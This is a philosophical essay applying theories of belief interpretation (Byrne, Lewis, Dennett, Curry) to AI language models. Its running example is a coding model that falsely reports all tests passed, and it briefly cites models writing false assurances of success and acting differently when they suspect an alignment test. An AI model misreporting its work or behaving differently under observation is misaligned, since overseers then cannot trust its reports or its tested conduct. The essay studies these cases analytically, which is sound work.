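Byrne gave the ideal interpreter an exact formulation in 1998, in order to reject it. Byrne's interpretivism is the thesis that every statement of the following form is true a priori, meaning that reflection on the concepts is enough to establish it:

A subject x believes that p if and only if an ideal interpreter with the right information, supposing there were one, would attribute that belief to x.

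This makes belief judgement-dependent, a notion Byrne takes from Crispin Wright and Mark Johnston. A concept is judgement-dependent if, as an a priori matter, it applies to exactly the things people would apply it to under ideal conditions. The conditions have to be substantial, because if "ideal" only meant "whatever it takes to get the right answer", every concept would be judgement-dependent. For the same reason, Byrne's interpreter can't start out knowing what the subject believes.

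Hossein Khani explains that Wright sets a further condition for treating a concept as judgement-dependent. Judges whose verdicts always match the facts might only be very good at detecting them, so one also has to show that there is no better explanation of the match than that the judgements determine the facts. Byrne doesn't think the biconditional states what makes someone a believer. The interpreter's verdict is one of her own beliefs, so facts about belief appear on both sides, and neither side is more basic.

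A judgement-dependent view need not be relativistic, since anyone who disagrees with the ideal judge is mistaken. Byrne adds that the ideal judge can be an idealized version of human beings as they actually are. If people had evolved to judge belief entirely by what a speaker says, as D does, the coding model's beliefs would still be the same, because the standard comes from actual people, not those hypothetical ones.

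Byrne finds two ideal interpreters in the literature. Dennett's, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, follows the unspoken rules people use to decide what somebody believes, but she never misapplies them, loses concentration or gets the non-mental facts wrong. She is allowed to know anything that ordinary people would count as evidence, down to blinks and reddening ears. Davidson's Radical Interpreter uses a method that nobody uses in daily life, working from limited data about which sounds a speaker produced in which circumstances.

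The Homely Interpreter has to observe her subject. Byrne compares her to a judge of paintings, who could not judge a painting from only a description of its patches of colour. The Radical Interpreter could work from a list of data without meeting the subject. A text-only language model narrows this difference, since a transcript contains everything a user would see. But the Homely Interpreter would read the transcript as ordinary English, while the Radical Interpreter would have to work out what the words mean.

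Alternatively, the subject may be the best judge. On Wright's account of intention, as Hossein Khani presents it, someone intends to do something if and only if she judges that she does, provided she has the concept, is paying attention and isn't deceiving herself. Others may assume she isn't deceiving herself unless they have evidence that she is. Hossein Khani argues that Davidson's view is closer to this than to the view Byrne attributes to him. A similar account of belief would make a model's reports about itself authoritative by default. But AISI's researchers found signs of motivated reasoning in Mythos 5, which is the sort of evidence that would override that default.

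### Subjects that notice the interpreter

One of Byrne's objections applies only to the Homely Interpreter. Byrne imagines a believer who gives off rays that confuse any interpreter nearby, and another who is invisible. A third has astonishing powers of perception and believes, on overwhelming evidence, that nobody is observing him. If an interpreter watched him, however discreetly, he would notice and give up that belief. So he has a belief that no Homely Interpreter could discover.

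Wright's work suggests limiting interpretationism to claims about what a subject would believe if an interpreter were present. Byrne replies that this leaves out every subject whom nobody is interpreting. This change also doesn't help with the rays, because an interpreter who was present would still get the answer wrong.

A language model that notices when it is being tested resembles the believer with astonishing perception. Gemini often suspected that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, and the newer Anthropic models in AISI's simulations raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 did. These findings rely on what the models wrote, so they miss any unexpressed suspicion. Suspecting a puzzle is also not quite the same as suspecting a safety test. Still, if a model ordinarily believes that its actions have real consequences, recognizing a test may remove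 the belief that researchers want to study.

However, interpreting a model doesn't require testing it. An engineer can read the log of an ordinary session after it has ended, and reading it then can't change what the model believed during the session. The model might even have believed that nobody would ever read the log, and the engineer could discover that belief by reading it. Models that notice tests therefore create a serious problem for experimenters, but unlike Byrne's imaginary believer, they aren't counterexamples to his interpretivism.

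Byrne's rays would confuse even an ideal interpreter. Models that raise their scores by writing false assurances of success have a similar but weaker effect on judges, because an ideal interpreter would check those assurances against the record.

### The unmentioned rabbit

Byrne's next objection, the problem of actuality, is harder to avoid. Someone walking alone glimpses a rabbit in tall grass, shows no sign of having seen it and soon forgets it. He briefly believes that there is a rabbit ahead, but he behaves exactly as he would have if he had missed it. An interpreter who knew only what he actually did would at best be unsure whether he had the belief. If he later said sincerely that he had seen no rabbits, she might deny that he ever had the belief.

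Looking inside his head might not help. Byrne says that even if a light bulb marked "rabbit" had lit up in his brain, it isn't an a priori truth that an interpreter could tell from this what he believed.

One reason to say the walker had the belief is that it could have affected what he did. If he disliked rabbits and had met a hunter just afterwards, he would have told the hunter about the rabbit. The interpreter therefore has to know what would have happened in situations that never arose. Byrne doubts that anyone could say which situations count. He also points out that ordinary people and anthropologists have no such knowledge beyond what they can infer from actual behaviour. He concludes that the arguments for interpretivism are mistaken if they start by idealizing such people.

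Engineers who study a language model are in a better position because they can observe what the model would have done. Suppose the log in the test-report example also contained a warning that the program used an outdated library, and the model never mentioned it. The engineers can restore the session to the point just after the model read the log, add a question about libraries and see what it answers. AISI's researchers used a similar method when they restarted Mythos 5 from an altered summary. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a single rerun proves little, but engineers can repeat the test many times and measure how often the model gives each answer.

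This removes much of Byrne's difficulty, but it doesn't determine which counterfactuals count. The walker has to answer the hunter from memory, whereas the log is still part of the model's input when the engineers ask their question. If the model mentions the outdated library, it may have registered the warning earlier or noticed it only because of the question. The engineers could delete the log before asking, but the model might then lose information it had registered.

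They could instead leave out the question and see whether the model avoids the library in later work. D would give more weight to the answers and C to the later work. Even two direct questions can give quite different results, as AISI's questions about the maintainer did. An ideal interpreter could know the result of every possible rerun and still need a rule for choosing among them, and C and D disagree about that rule.

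### Learning the subject's language

An interpreter also has to understand what her subject says. If the Homely Interpreter were given the subject's language from the start, she would in effect be given facts about the subject's beliefs. She would therefore have to learn the language, but Byrne sees little hope of showing that an idealized version of himself, moved to China, would be certain to learn Chinese by everyday methods.

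Davidson might answer that the Radical Interpreter must be able to succeed because language is public. Byrne's reconstruction of this argument starts from the claim that nobody can have a private language. Other people must therefore be able to know what a speaker's sentences mean, and they can know this only by observing the speaker's behaviour. So it must be possible to learn any language by observing someone who speaks it.

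Byrne replies that the conclusion doesn't follow even if the premises are true. People who already share the language can know what its sentences mean, and the premises don't require that anyone could learn it from scratch. Even if others could learn it from talkative speakers, the person they want to interpret might say too little to reveal it.

Most language models write in languages that their interpreters already know, but this helps only if a model uses words as people do, and H denied that about "passed". An AI system with a language of its own would be a harder case. Byrne notes that if the ideal interpreter is an idealized human being, interpretivism seems to imply that no believer could speak a language that human beings can't interpret. Davidson accepted this conclusion. But people's inability to interpret an AI system's language seems the wrong sort of reason to deny that the system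 has beliefs, because that inability depends partly on people's own limits.

### Guaranteeing only some beliefs

Byrne's objections mostly show that an ideal interpreter might miss some of a subject's beliefs. An interpretivist could therefore make the weaker claim that the subject has every belief the ideal interpreter attributes, and perhaps others.

Byrne argues that this fails too. Suppose someone looks at a cup on a table in good light, says that there is a cup there, and reaches for it when the tea is ready. He seems to believe that there is a cup on the table. But he may think the cup is an illusion and be hiding this. To rule that out, the interpreter again has to know what he would have done in other circumstances.

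Byrne admits that his example is a little wild, but a similar case is a practical worry with AI. A model may decline to attack a stranger's software because it believes the stranger is real, or because it believes somebody is checking whether it attacks strangers. AISI couldn't rule out the second explanation for the newer Anthropic models.

Byrne mentions one last, weaker version of interpretationism, on which the interpreter's verdict guarantees only that the subject has a mind. He connects this with Alan Turing's test, which counts a machine as thinking if it can pass for human in typed conversation. He thinks this version might be made very hard to refute. But the developer wants to know whether the coding model believed that two tests failed, and learning only that the model has some beliefs would not answer that question.

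### What human practice fixes

Even if Byrne's objections had answers, the Homely Interpreter would still need rules. She takes them from human beings as they actually are. This excludes the rules of merely possible people but doesn't resolve disagreement among actual people, and Curry's priest and deacon could both belong to an actual church.

The rules people use to interpret one another work well because what people say usually fits what they do. When a model's answers and actions don't match, as Mythos 5's didn't, people have no settled practice for choosing between them. One Homely Interpreter might then perfect the habit of going by answers, and another that of going by actions. Byrne briefly allows that two acceptable interpreters might disagree, and treats the belief as indeterminate if they do. So idealizing the interpreter would not vindicate either C or D.

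The practice of ascribing beliefs may become more settled. Mölder (2018), in *Mind Re-ascribed*, argues that folk psychology, the everyday framework of beliefs and desires, can absorb ideas from science. For example, he cites other writers' suggestion that neuroscience might change how courts assess responsibility. People might similarly learn to treat some internal signal as a sign that a model doubts its own report. But Mölder adds that if scientists used criteria with no link to ordinary practice, people would think the scientists were no longer talking about beliefs.

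He also says that whether such a change alters an old category or creates a new one is ultimately a matter of policy. So it is unclear which practice counts as that of human beings "as they actually are." Many questions about what models believe may have no answer under the practice of 2026, and their answers under the practice of 2050 depend partly on decisions that nobody has made yet.

### Poslajko's dilemma

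Drawing on Byrne's criticisms, Poslajko argues that interpretivists who accept judgement-dependence have no good choice of interpreter. An ideal interpreter does something so unlike real interpretation that the theory becomes useless. If the interpreter is an ordinary person, and the subject has a belief exactly when she attributes it, she can never be mistaken. For example, if a customer trusted the coding model's report and concluded that the model believed all the tests had passed, the model would have that belief.

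This is decisive against tying belief to ordinary people's verdicts. The complaint about ideal interpreters is weaker. In *Interpretivism and "Canonical" Ascriptions*, Jackman answers a similar worry by arguing that an ordinary attribution is true if it matches the one an ideal interpreter would make, even if the person making it knew far less. Jackman compares this with a common reading of the philosopher C. S. Peirce, on which a belief is true if people would hold it at the ideal end of inquiry. Some present beliefs can be true on that view even though inquiry hasn't ended. In the same way, a customer who hasn't looked inside the model could still be right that it lied.

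Jackman is more worried that there may be no determinate ideal interpreter. An ideal interpreter would presumably give the interpretation that fits all the evidence most coherently. But if no set of rules can fully capture what it is to be rational, as Davidson thought, there may be no single most coherent interpretation. The subject's beliefs would then be indeterminate. On a stricter reading, the subject would have no beliefs at all, because no attribution would meet the standard.

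Mölder avoids both kinds of interpreter with a standard that ordinary people can sometimes meet. Mölder holds in *Belief* that people have the mental states that are canonically ascribable to them. An ascription is canonical if it makes coherent sense of the subject's behaviour, surroundings, background and other mental states, and would not need revision if somebody made it. Interpreters can be wrong because their ascriptions can fall short of this standard. Jackman quotes Mölder as allowing that when canonical ascriptions vary, the subject has all the states they ascribe.

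That policy gives an odd result in the test-report example. If L and M both met the standard, the model would believe both that two tests failed and that all of them passed. People sometimes have contradictory beliefs, but neither L nor M attributes contradictory beliefs to this model.

Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, responds differently, by making belief depend on how an interpreter conceives of a belief rather than on her judgement about who has it.

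### Doing without an interpreter

An interpretationist can avoid these difficulties by denying that the theory needs an interpreter. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, says that imagining a knower who works out Karl's beliefs is safe only "so long as we can take it or leave it alone".

Without the knower, there is nobody for Byrne's strange believers to confuse, and nobody who has to notice them. The unmentioned rabbit is no longer a problem, because Lewis's physical facts include what Karl would have done in other situations. Karl's language doesn't have to be learnable, since the facts can determine what his sentences mean even if no human could work it out. Byrne's objections don't apply to a view like this, and he says he isn't attacking the claim that behavioural dispositions determine mental states.

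Something still has to select one interpretation over others, and Lewis gives that job to the common-sense theory of persons. He states six principles:

- Charity: Karl should believe and desire what he ought to, allowing for mistakes that his evidence and training would explain.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does.
- Truthfulness: his sentences should have meanings on which he and the people he talks to normally try to speak truly and expect one another to do so.
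- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should determine what his sentences mean.
- Manifestation: his beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say, unless he has a special reason for deception.
- Triangle: his attitudes should be the same whether one states them in his language or in ours.

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, explains that for Lewis, belief and desire are whatever states play the roles that folk psychology describes. Folk psychology describes people who are roughly rational and make mistakes, so it doesn't require perfect rationality.

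Ball, who clarifies interpretationism without endorsing it, keeps a small role for the interpreter. He argues that a correct interpretation can't depend on one interpreter's particular interests. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we could not understand it. Ball thinks this is mainly because lions care about different things than we do. If so, a correct interpretation of a lion should reflect what matters to the lion, not to the human interpreter.

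On Ball's account, the only interest the interpreter contributes is an interest in truth, which every agent has. He takes from John Hawthorne the argument that anyone interested in whether it is raining is, by a short step of logic, interested in whether it is true that it is raining. This shared interest makes it appropriate for interpreters to attribute attitudes whose contents can be true or false. It affects how people should interpret, but the physical facts may still determine what the lion believes.

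Ball's argument rules out an interpretation of the coding model that is better only because it suits the developer. It does not help us choose between L and M, because both attribute beliefs that can be true or false.

### Whether the choice of standard brings relativity back

Under Lewis's principle of charity, Karl should believe what *we* think he ought to believe. Lewis anticipates the complaint that this is only our opinion, and asks whether we should prefer to go by an opinion we don't hold. This is a fair reply, but people with other views about what is reasonable could say the same. In his improved version, we look for a single method of reasoning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. People who reason differently might need a different method, and might then attribute different beliefs to him.

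However, Lewis also holds that the common-sense theory defines the word "belief". People with a very different theory would have a different concept, so their verdicts wouldn't contradict ours. This is a good answer to the relativist if the shared theory is definite enough to select an interpretation. Curry's evidence that people attribute beliefs by many norms is some reason to doubt that it is.

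The doubt is stronger for AI. Lewis considers it well confirmed that, with some exceptions, every human has a system of beliefs and desires that fits the theory. Nobody has confirmed this for language models, and two of his principles seem to favor different interpretations of the coding model. Manifestation supports D, because the model names the failed tests when asked. Rationalization gives C some support, because a belief that the code works would give the model a good reason to build on it.

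Lewis could readily accept this. Elliott reports that Lewis expected folk psychology to be mostly indefinite about rare and unusual cases, since it isn't worth preparing for puzzles that will mostly never arise. Lewis also wrote that what Karl believes is indeterminate wherever the physical facts don't settle it. On his view, then, C and D's dispute would show that the coding model's belief is indeterminate, not that it is relative to either of them.

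But puzzles about AI do arise, and people have practical reasons to settle them. Chalmers suggests that explaining AI systems well may require "conceptual engineering", in which researchers replace belief and desire with more precise categories. Lewis wanted to keep specialist science out of the theory that defines belief because he thought letting it in would change the subject. If two laboratories refined the concept of belief differently, each might be right about the same model by its own definition. This would be an unsurprising kind of relativity, and the laboratories could avoid confusion by using different words.

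A more troublesome choice is which others to count as the AI's kind. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, called his original statement of the problem "unduly individualistic", because it considered Karl alone and not others of his kind. Karl's kind is fairly obvious, but a coding model's could be the copies that share its weights, language models in general, or even the human programmers whose text it learned from. Suppose an internal state normally goes with doubt in other language models but not in copies of this one. Whether the state counts as doubt in this model might depend on which group an interpreter compares it with, and the common-sense theory of persons gives no obvious way to choose.

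## Whether patterns in behaviour are objective

Dennett offered realists another reply, that beliefs are patterns in behaviour that exist whether or not anybody notices them. If he is right, an interpretation that captures the patterns more fully is better no matter who is interpreting, and step 5 of the argument for relativism fails. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he called his position "mild realism" and placed it between Fodor's view that beliefs are structures in the brain and Richard Rorty's view, as Dennett described it, that the pattern is only in the eyes of the beholders.

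### Patterns as short descriptions

Dennett's simplest examples are six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. In each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, so the rows together form five black squares, a pattern he calls "bar code". The program that printed the pictures added random errors, to 1 per cent of the dots in the cleanest picture and 50 per cent in the worst. To send an exact copy of a picture, someone can specify every dot, which takes 900 bits, or state the bar-code rule and list the exceptions. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a description shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

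If a rule gets a fraction e of n dots wrong, an efficient list of the exceptions takes about this many bits:

n × [−e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)]

Subtracting this from 900 gives the most bits that the rule itself can take before it stops saving space.

| Dots that break the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Bits left for the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 730 | 170 |
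| 33% | 823 | 77 |
| 50% | 900 | 0 |

By this criterion, the worst picture contains no bar code, even though the same program produced it. The picture with 33 per cent noise is borderline, because the bar code is real there only if one can state the rule in fewer than 77 bits.

A pattern can exist without anyone seeing it. If someone rewrote a slightly noisy picture as a string of hexadecimal digits, people would see only a jumble, but the data would still have a short description. Dennett adds that creatures with other senses or interests might easily notice patterns that we miss.

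His next example, John Conway's Game of Life, is closer to a believer. Each cell on a grid is either on or off and has eight neighbours. If exactly three neighbours are on, the cell is on at the next step. If exactly two are on, it stays as it is, and otherwise it is off. Some groups of cells, called gliders, travel across the grid, and other groups destroy them. In principle, one could build a computer from such parts, using around ten trillion cells, and have it play chess against itself.

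Someone who applied the rule to every cell could predict this grid perfectly without noticing the chess. Someone who did notice it could predict the grid's future with far less computation by working out a good move, but might be wrong if the program played badly or stray cells damaged the machine. Nothing on the grid is hidden from either observer, so the chess is a real pattern that a person with complete physical knowledge can miss. An engineer who can read every number inside a language model could miss a pattern in its behaviour in much the same way.

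### Two real patterns in one person

Two observers can also find different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines that Jones relies on the bar code and accepts a high error rate. Brown finds some order in the errors and uses a much more complicated rule to reduce his rate to 5 per cent. If they bet on the next dot at odds that allow for their expected mistakes, both will get rich. Brown may say that his pattern is more real, but Jones can answer that his is easier to use, so he can place more bets.

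People make the same trade-off between simplicity and accuracy when they interpret one another. Dennett thinks biological and cultural evolution have mostly made it for us, which may be why we seldom notice it. We have had no comparable preparation for interpreting language models.

Suppose Brown and Jones now interpret a woman called Ella. Their accounts of her beliefs and desires are broadly similar but differ in detail, and sometimes they make different predictions. In Dennett's most dramatic case, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. If she does, Jones can count this among the errors he expected, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Each will be right some of the time when they disagree, and there may be no pattern in who is right that would help either to improve. In that case, Dennett says,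 "no deeper fact of the matter" could show that only one account gives Ella's real beliefs.

He doesn't think every interpretation can survive this way. Someone who says that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil, and so didn't think the gun was loaded, will soon need further stories to support that one.

Dennett considers the objection that a closer look at Ella just before she acted would favour Brown. He accepts that it would, but says that anyone who looked so closely would have left the intentional stance for the design or physical stance. This answer is less convincing for an interpretationist who follows Lewis and counts inner facts as evidence. Engineers routinely examine the insides of language models, and the ties Dennett describes between rival interpretations would be rarer if interpreters could use everything they know.

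Davidson denied that there could be such ties, and Curry quotes him as calling the issue of prediction "something of a red herring". Dennett replied that Davidson's comparison with Celsius and Fahrenheit was poor, because Brown and Jones may disagree about what Ella will do next. The betting example supports Dennett by showing that conflicting patterns can exist in the same data. But it doesn't refute Davidson, whose standard was charity, unless the two interpretations are equally charitable as well as equally predictive. Engel (1995), in *Le « patternalisme » de Dennett*, thinks Dennett's patterns are too weak and indeterminate to support our realist intuitions about the mind, and that Davidson's are more realistic but still fall short.

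A footnote in Dennett's paper describes a case more like the dispute between C and D. Two people agree exactly about what a machine will do but interpret it as different Turing machines (idealised computers), so they disagree about which of its outputs are errors. Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer. C and D also agree about everything the coding model will do, but C treats its correct answers about the failed tests as the anomaly, while D treats its reliance on the repaired code as the anomaly.

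### Counting the bits

Minimum description length, a method from statistics, compares interpretations by their description lengths rather than by anyone's opinion. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) explains that it favours the explanation with the smallest total length, counting both the explanation and what it leaves unexplained.

Suppose a model has answered yes or no to 1,000 questions about whether a program is ready for release. On a simple interpretation, the model believes that a program is ready whenever its tests have passed. This interpretation takes 50 bits to state and mispredicts 5 per cent of the answers. A more detailed interpretation adds beliefs about which tests are unreliable. It takes 180 bits and mispredicts 2 per cent.

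| Description | Rule | Exceptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all the answers | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Simple interpretation | 50 | 286 | 336 |
| Detailed interpretation | 180 | 141 | **321** |
| Detailed interpretation in another language | 200 | 141 | 341 |

Both interpretations describe real patterns by a wide margin. The simple one would save space in any language that could state it in fewer than 714 bits, and the detailed one in any that could state it in fewer than 859. Their ranking depends much more on the language. The detailed interpretation wins by 15 bits, but in a language that needs 20 more bits to state the detailed rule, the simple one wins by 5. If the two attribute different beliefs about some program, which belief the model has would depend on the choice of language.

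The invariance theorem limits how much the language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that, for all data x:

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof uses a translator, written in V, that can run any program written in U. Adding the translator to the shortest U program for x gives a V program for x, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) plus the translator's length. The same argument works with U and V swapped. The constant c is the length of the longer translator, so it depends on the languages but not on the data.

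With enough data, a constant difference becomes unimportant. If the error rates stayed the same over 10,000 answers, the simple interpretation would take 2,914 bits. The detailed one would take 1,594 bits in the first language and 1,614 in the second, so it would be much shorter in both. It becomes shorter than the simple one after about 900 answers in the first language and about 1,030 in the second. Which interpretation is shorter at 1,000 answers depends on the language only because 1,000 falls between those two thresholds.

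But real interpreters always have finite data, and a translator between two realistic languages can easily be thousands of bits long. A sufficiently contrived language could reverse any ranking. Lewis's preference for eligible contents might exclude contrived languages, but interpreters can disagree about which contents are natural, as G and H do.

More data also helps only when one interpretation predicts better than the other. C's and D's interpretations make the same predictions, so their exceptions take equally long to list and only the lengths of their rules can differ. This difference will stay the same however long the model runs, and a change of language could reverse it. The theorem is therefore least useful for the disputes that most support relativism.

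Combining interpretations is more useful for rivals like Brown and Jones. Suppose that each has a 180-bit interpretation that gets 2 per cent of a model's answers wrong, and that they are never wrong about the same answer. Someone who uses both interpretations only needs to record which was right for the 4 per cent of answers on which they conflict, at one bit each. For 1,000 answers, the combined description takes 400 bits, while either interpretation alone takes 321, including corrections for its errors. For 10,000 answers, the combined description is shorter, at 760 bits compared with 1,594.

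Dennett may be right that neither Brown nor Jones can improve his guesses about the contested cases, but each can learn from the other when to be unsure. In the long run, the shortest description leaves those cases open. This is a reason to call the beliefs Brown and Jones disagree about indeterminate rather than relative to either of them.

### What makes recognition correct

Dennett defines real patterns by compression, but he also says that a pattern is "by definition" a candidate for recognition. In "Pattern and Being", the philosopher John Haugeland asked how these ideas fit together. Recognition is meaningful only if it can be mistaken, and compression alone doesn't explain what would make it mistaken.

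*Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* describes the answer Haugeland gives in his later book, *Having Thought*. Suppose someone takes a distant animal for a deer and then, from close up, sees a cow. The two sightings conflict only because deer don't turn into cows. Haugeland calls such principles constitutive standards, and thinks we can recognise objects as independent of us only if we are committed to some of these standards. For beliefs, the standard is rationality. If a supposed belief doesn't fit rationally with the subject's other attitudes, the interpreter must explain the misfit or give up the attribution.

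C and D seem committed to different standards. If standards define the objects they apply to, C and D are talking about different things. *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution* objects to this feature of Haugeland's view. If all cats turned out to be robots, Haugeland would have to say that there had never been any cats, but it would be more natural to say that we had been wrong about what cats are. People might also be wrong about what belief requires. In that case C or D could be mistaken, though it is hard to see what discovery would show which of them was.

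Haugeland also thought the relevant norms were social, which would exclude animals and chess computers. In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) replied that social norms could develop only among creatures that already tracked truth and avoided error. He gave the example of a robot that gathers firewood, toward which one could take the intentional stance although its task involves no social institutions. He thought saying what a biological mechanism is for also requires interpretation, so he didn't claim that biology removes indeterminacy.

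### Stricter tests for real patterns

James Ladyman and Don Ross proposed a stricter criterion in 2007. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, explains that they wanted to prevent an explosion in the number of real patterns, and to stop a pattern's reality from depending on how much noise an observer tolerates. They set three conditions:

- The pattern must be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about unobserved cases.
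- A model must encode information about it with less logical depth than the full list of data. Logical depth is, roughly, how much computation it takes to produce the data from a nearly shortest description.
- No physically possible device could make the same projections from another real pattern with less logical depth.

McAllister thinks the third condition allows only one real pattern in each set of data, and that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect only one. He uses the example of sea level measurements. Sea level is about twenty kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates, and some 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity varies. Tides and currents add smaller differences. All these patterns exist in the same measurements, and each has its own cause.

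However, the third condition can also be read less strictly, as excluding a pattern only when a shallower one makes it redundant. The equatorial bulge doesn't predict the difference between Iceland and Sri Lanka, so both patterns could be real. On this reading, the condition wouldn't settle C and D's dispute either, because the pattern in the coding model's answers and the pattern in what it relies on cover different behaviour, and neither makes the other redundant.

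McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. Any set of data is the sum of any pattern and a remainder, and he argues that because the world causes all of the data, something in the world must cause each part. This doesn't follow. If one cause contributes 6 to a measurement of 10 and another contributes 4, we can still write 10 as 7 plus 3, but that doesn't mean anything contributed 7. His conclusion would also make the realist's reply useless, because if every pattern is real, a pattern's being real is no reason to prefer one interpretation over another.

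### Measuring goals and beliefs in AI systems

Researchers have started to measure how well descriptions in terms of goals and beliefs fit AI systems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an early method, published by Orseau and colleagues in 2018, that calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". Orseau and colleagues tested the method only on small grid worlds.

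*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a score. The researcher chooses a utility function, works out how a system would behave if it pursued that goal but was otherwise as random as possible, and checks how well this predicts what the system does. If the system chooses between two options and 95 per cent of its choices serve the goal, the prediction saves about 0.71 bits per choice compared with tossing a coin. The simple interpretation above saved the same amount per answer, before counting the bits needed to state its rule.

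The score depends on the goal, or the set of possible goals, that the researcher starts with. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of the same idea, likewise allows that there are generally many ways to interpret one system as an agent. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further, arguing that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Dependence on a starting hypothesis does not show this, because two researchers who test the same goal on the same behaviour with the same method should get the same score, though they may still disagree about which goals are worth testing.

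A low score can also mislead, because a system may have a goal but lack the ability to achieve it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) therefore tests an agent's abilities first. It then changes the agent's grid world in ways that shouldn't make the task harder, and combines the results with probes of the agent's internal activity.

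The results for language models are encouraging for interpretationists. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that attributing beliefs to highly capable models predicts their behaviour well, but that doing so is less useful for early models. The experiments covered only single decisions, and the paper acknowledges that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

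*Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents that must choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, defends talk of goals in a similar way. Inferring an agent's goal from the first half of a run usually made the second half much easier to predict. But the agents' written reasoning fluctuated so much that it was often hard to tell whether an agent held a specific belief at a given moment. The developer's question about the coding model is of this harder kind because it concerns one belief at the time of one report.

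### Which pattern is the belief

Once people agree on the data and the language, whether an interpretation shortens the description is a matter of calculation rather than opinion. This excludes many bad interpretations. Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with astrology, whose followers also see patterns everywhere but have never got rich by betting on them, "only by selling the patterns to others".

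C and D can both pass this test. One real pattern in the coding model's behaviour connects what it read in the log with what it tells people who ask. Another connects its planning with the assumption that the code is sound. C and D can each accept that the other's pattern exists, but they disagree about which one determines whether the model believes two tests failed.

In his 1993 replies, Dennett distinguished the question of which belief a state is from the question "which belief should we call it?", and preferred the second. He advised that if someone fails to appreciate important consequences of a proposition, we should look for another proposition that comes closer to what the person can do. This advice is sensible for the coding model, which may believe only that the log lists two failures, since "two tests failed" fits its planning badly and "all tests passed" fits its answers badly.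 Dennett also allowed that a system could respond to information systematically in a way that no single proposition captures, in which case neither C's sentence nor D's would be quite right.

But if several propositions come equally close, the patterns alone can't determine which to use. The two patterns in the coding model's behaviour would exist even if C and D had never studied it, but which of them counts as the belief that two tests failed may still depend on an interpreter. Curry bases his relativism on this sort of dependence.

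## Accepting that belief is relative to an interpreter

An interpretationist can also accept the conclusion of the six-step argument but deny that it does much harm, as Curry does. On his view, C and D can both be right about the coding model, and people can go on attributing beliefs and making mistakes about them much as they always have.

Curry combines interpretationism with dispositionalism, the view that to believe something is to be disposed to act, react, think and feel in a certain pattern. An interpreter has a working conception of what someone with a given belief is like. A person has the belief, relative to that interpreter, if their dispositions fit the conception well enough. Curry calls the conception a "model" and his view "model-dependence", but "conception" is less confusing when the believer is an AI model.

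### Many conceptions of belief

The argument begins with evidence that people conceive of beliefs differently. Curry cites research showing that children in different cultures learn to attribute beliefs at different ages. Cecilia Heyes and Chris Frith argue that adults teach children to interpret minds, and that culture therefore strongly affects how people think of beliefs. People in cultures with few words for mental states seem to have coarser conceptions of belief. People in collectivist cultures are less likely than those in individualist ones to attribute abnormal beliefs to their compatriots. Within a culture, people think about insiders' beliefs in more detail than outsiders', and sharing a hobby can be enough to make someone an insider.

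Much of this evidence is indirect. Someone who rarely attributes strange beliefs to compatriots may expect them to have ordinary beliefs, without having a different idea of what belief is. A coarse vocabulary may lead people to draw fewer distinctions without leading them to conflicting verdicts. A better test would be to give people from different groups the same full description of a person's dispositions and ask them whether that person has a certain belief. Curry himself says only that it is plausible that conceptions of belief vary in this way.

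Curry next gives interpretationists two options for understanding norms such as Davidson's charity and Dennett's predictive success. The first is to say that norms help determine what people believe, but then different norms will apply to attributions made for different purposes. If the deacon wants to predict which awkward questions the parishioner will ask, and the priest wants to unite the parish, each may have the better conception for his purpose. The second is to say that norms only recommend some conceptions over others and don't determine what anyone believes. Curry prefers the second option but thinks both lead to relativism.

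He illustrates the second option with colour. A black bear may see a ripe raspberry as brighter than a person does, which would help the bear find it among the leaves. The person might be better off seeing raspberries as the bear does, but isn't mistaken about their colour. Likewise, an interpreter whose conception of belief is less useful than someone else's need not be wrong about what anyone believes.

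Curry says that the conceptions people actually have determine beliefs, and that an ideal of prediction shows only which conceptions they ought to have. A follower of Dennett can reply that Dennett offered prediction as a test of which attributions are true, and that the test applies even if nobody uses the best conception. The evidence that people's conceptions vary doesn't settle which of these accounts of truth is right.

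### How an interpreter can be wrong

Curry shows that relativism doesn't make every attribution of belief true, which would make it hard to take seriously. In his example, George pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. He condemns factory farming and refuses meat in front of her, so she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. On Nadia's conception, someone with that belief avoids burgers even when alone and is sincere about factory farming. George does neither, so he lacks the belief by her own conception, and her judgement is false. Curry thus avoids the half of Poslajko's dilemma on which ordinary interpreters can never be mistaken, and Poslajko accepts that this reply works.

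The same applies to the coding model. Suppose a customer agrees with D that a model believes what it says when asked directly, but has seen only the final report. She concludes that the model believes all the tests passed. She is wrong by her own conception, because the model would name the two failed tests if she asked. A and B's dispute also has a right answer if they share a conception. Relativity matters only for interpreters like C and D, whose conceptions differ. The model believes that two tests failed relative to D's conception, which makes its report a lie, but it believes that they passed relative to C's, which makes the report a mistake.

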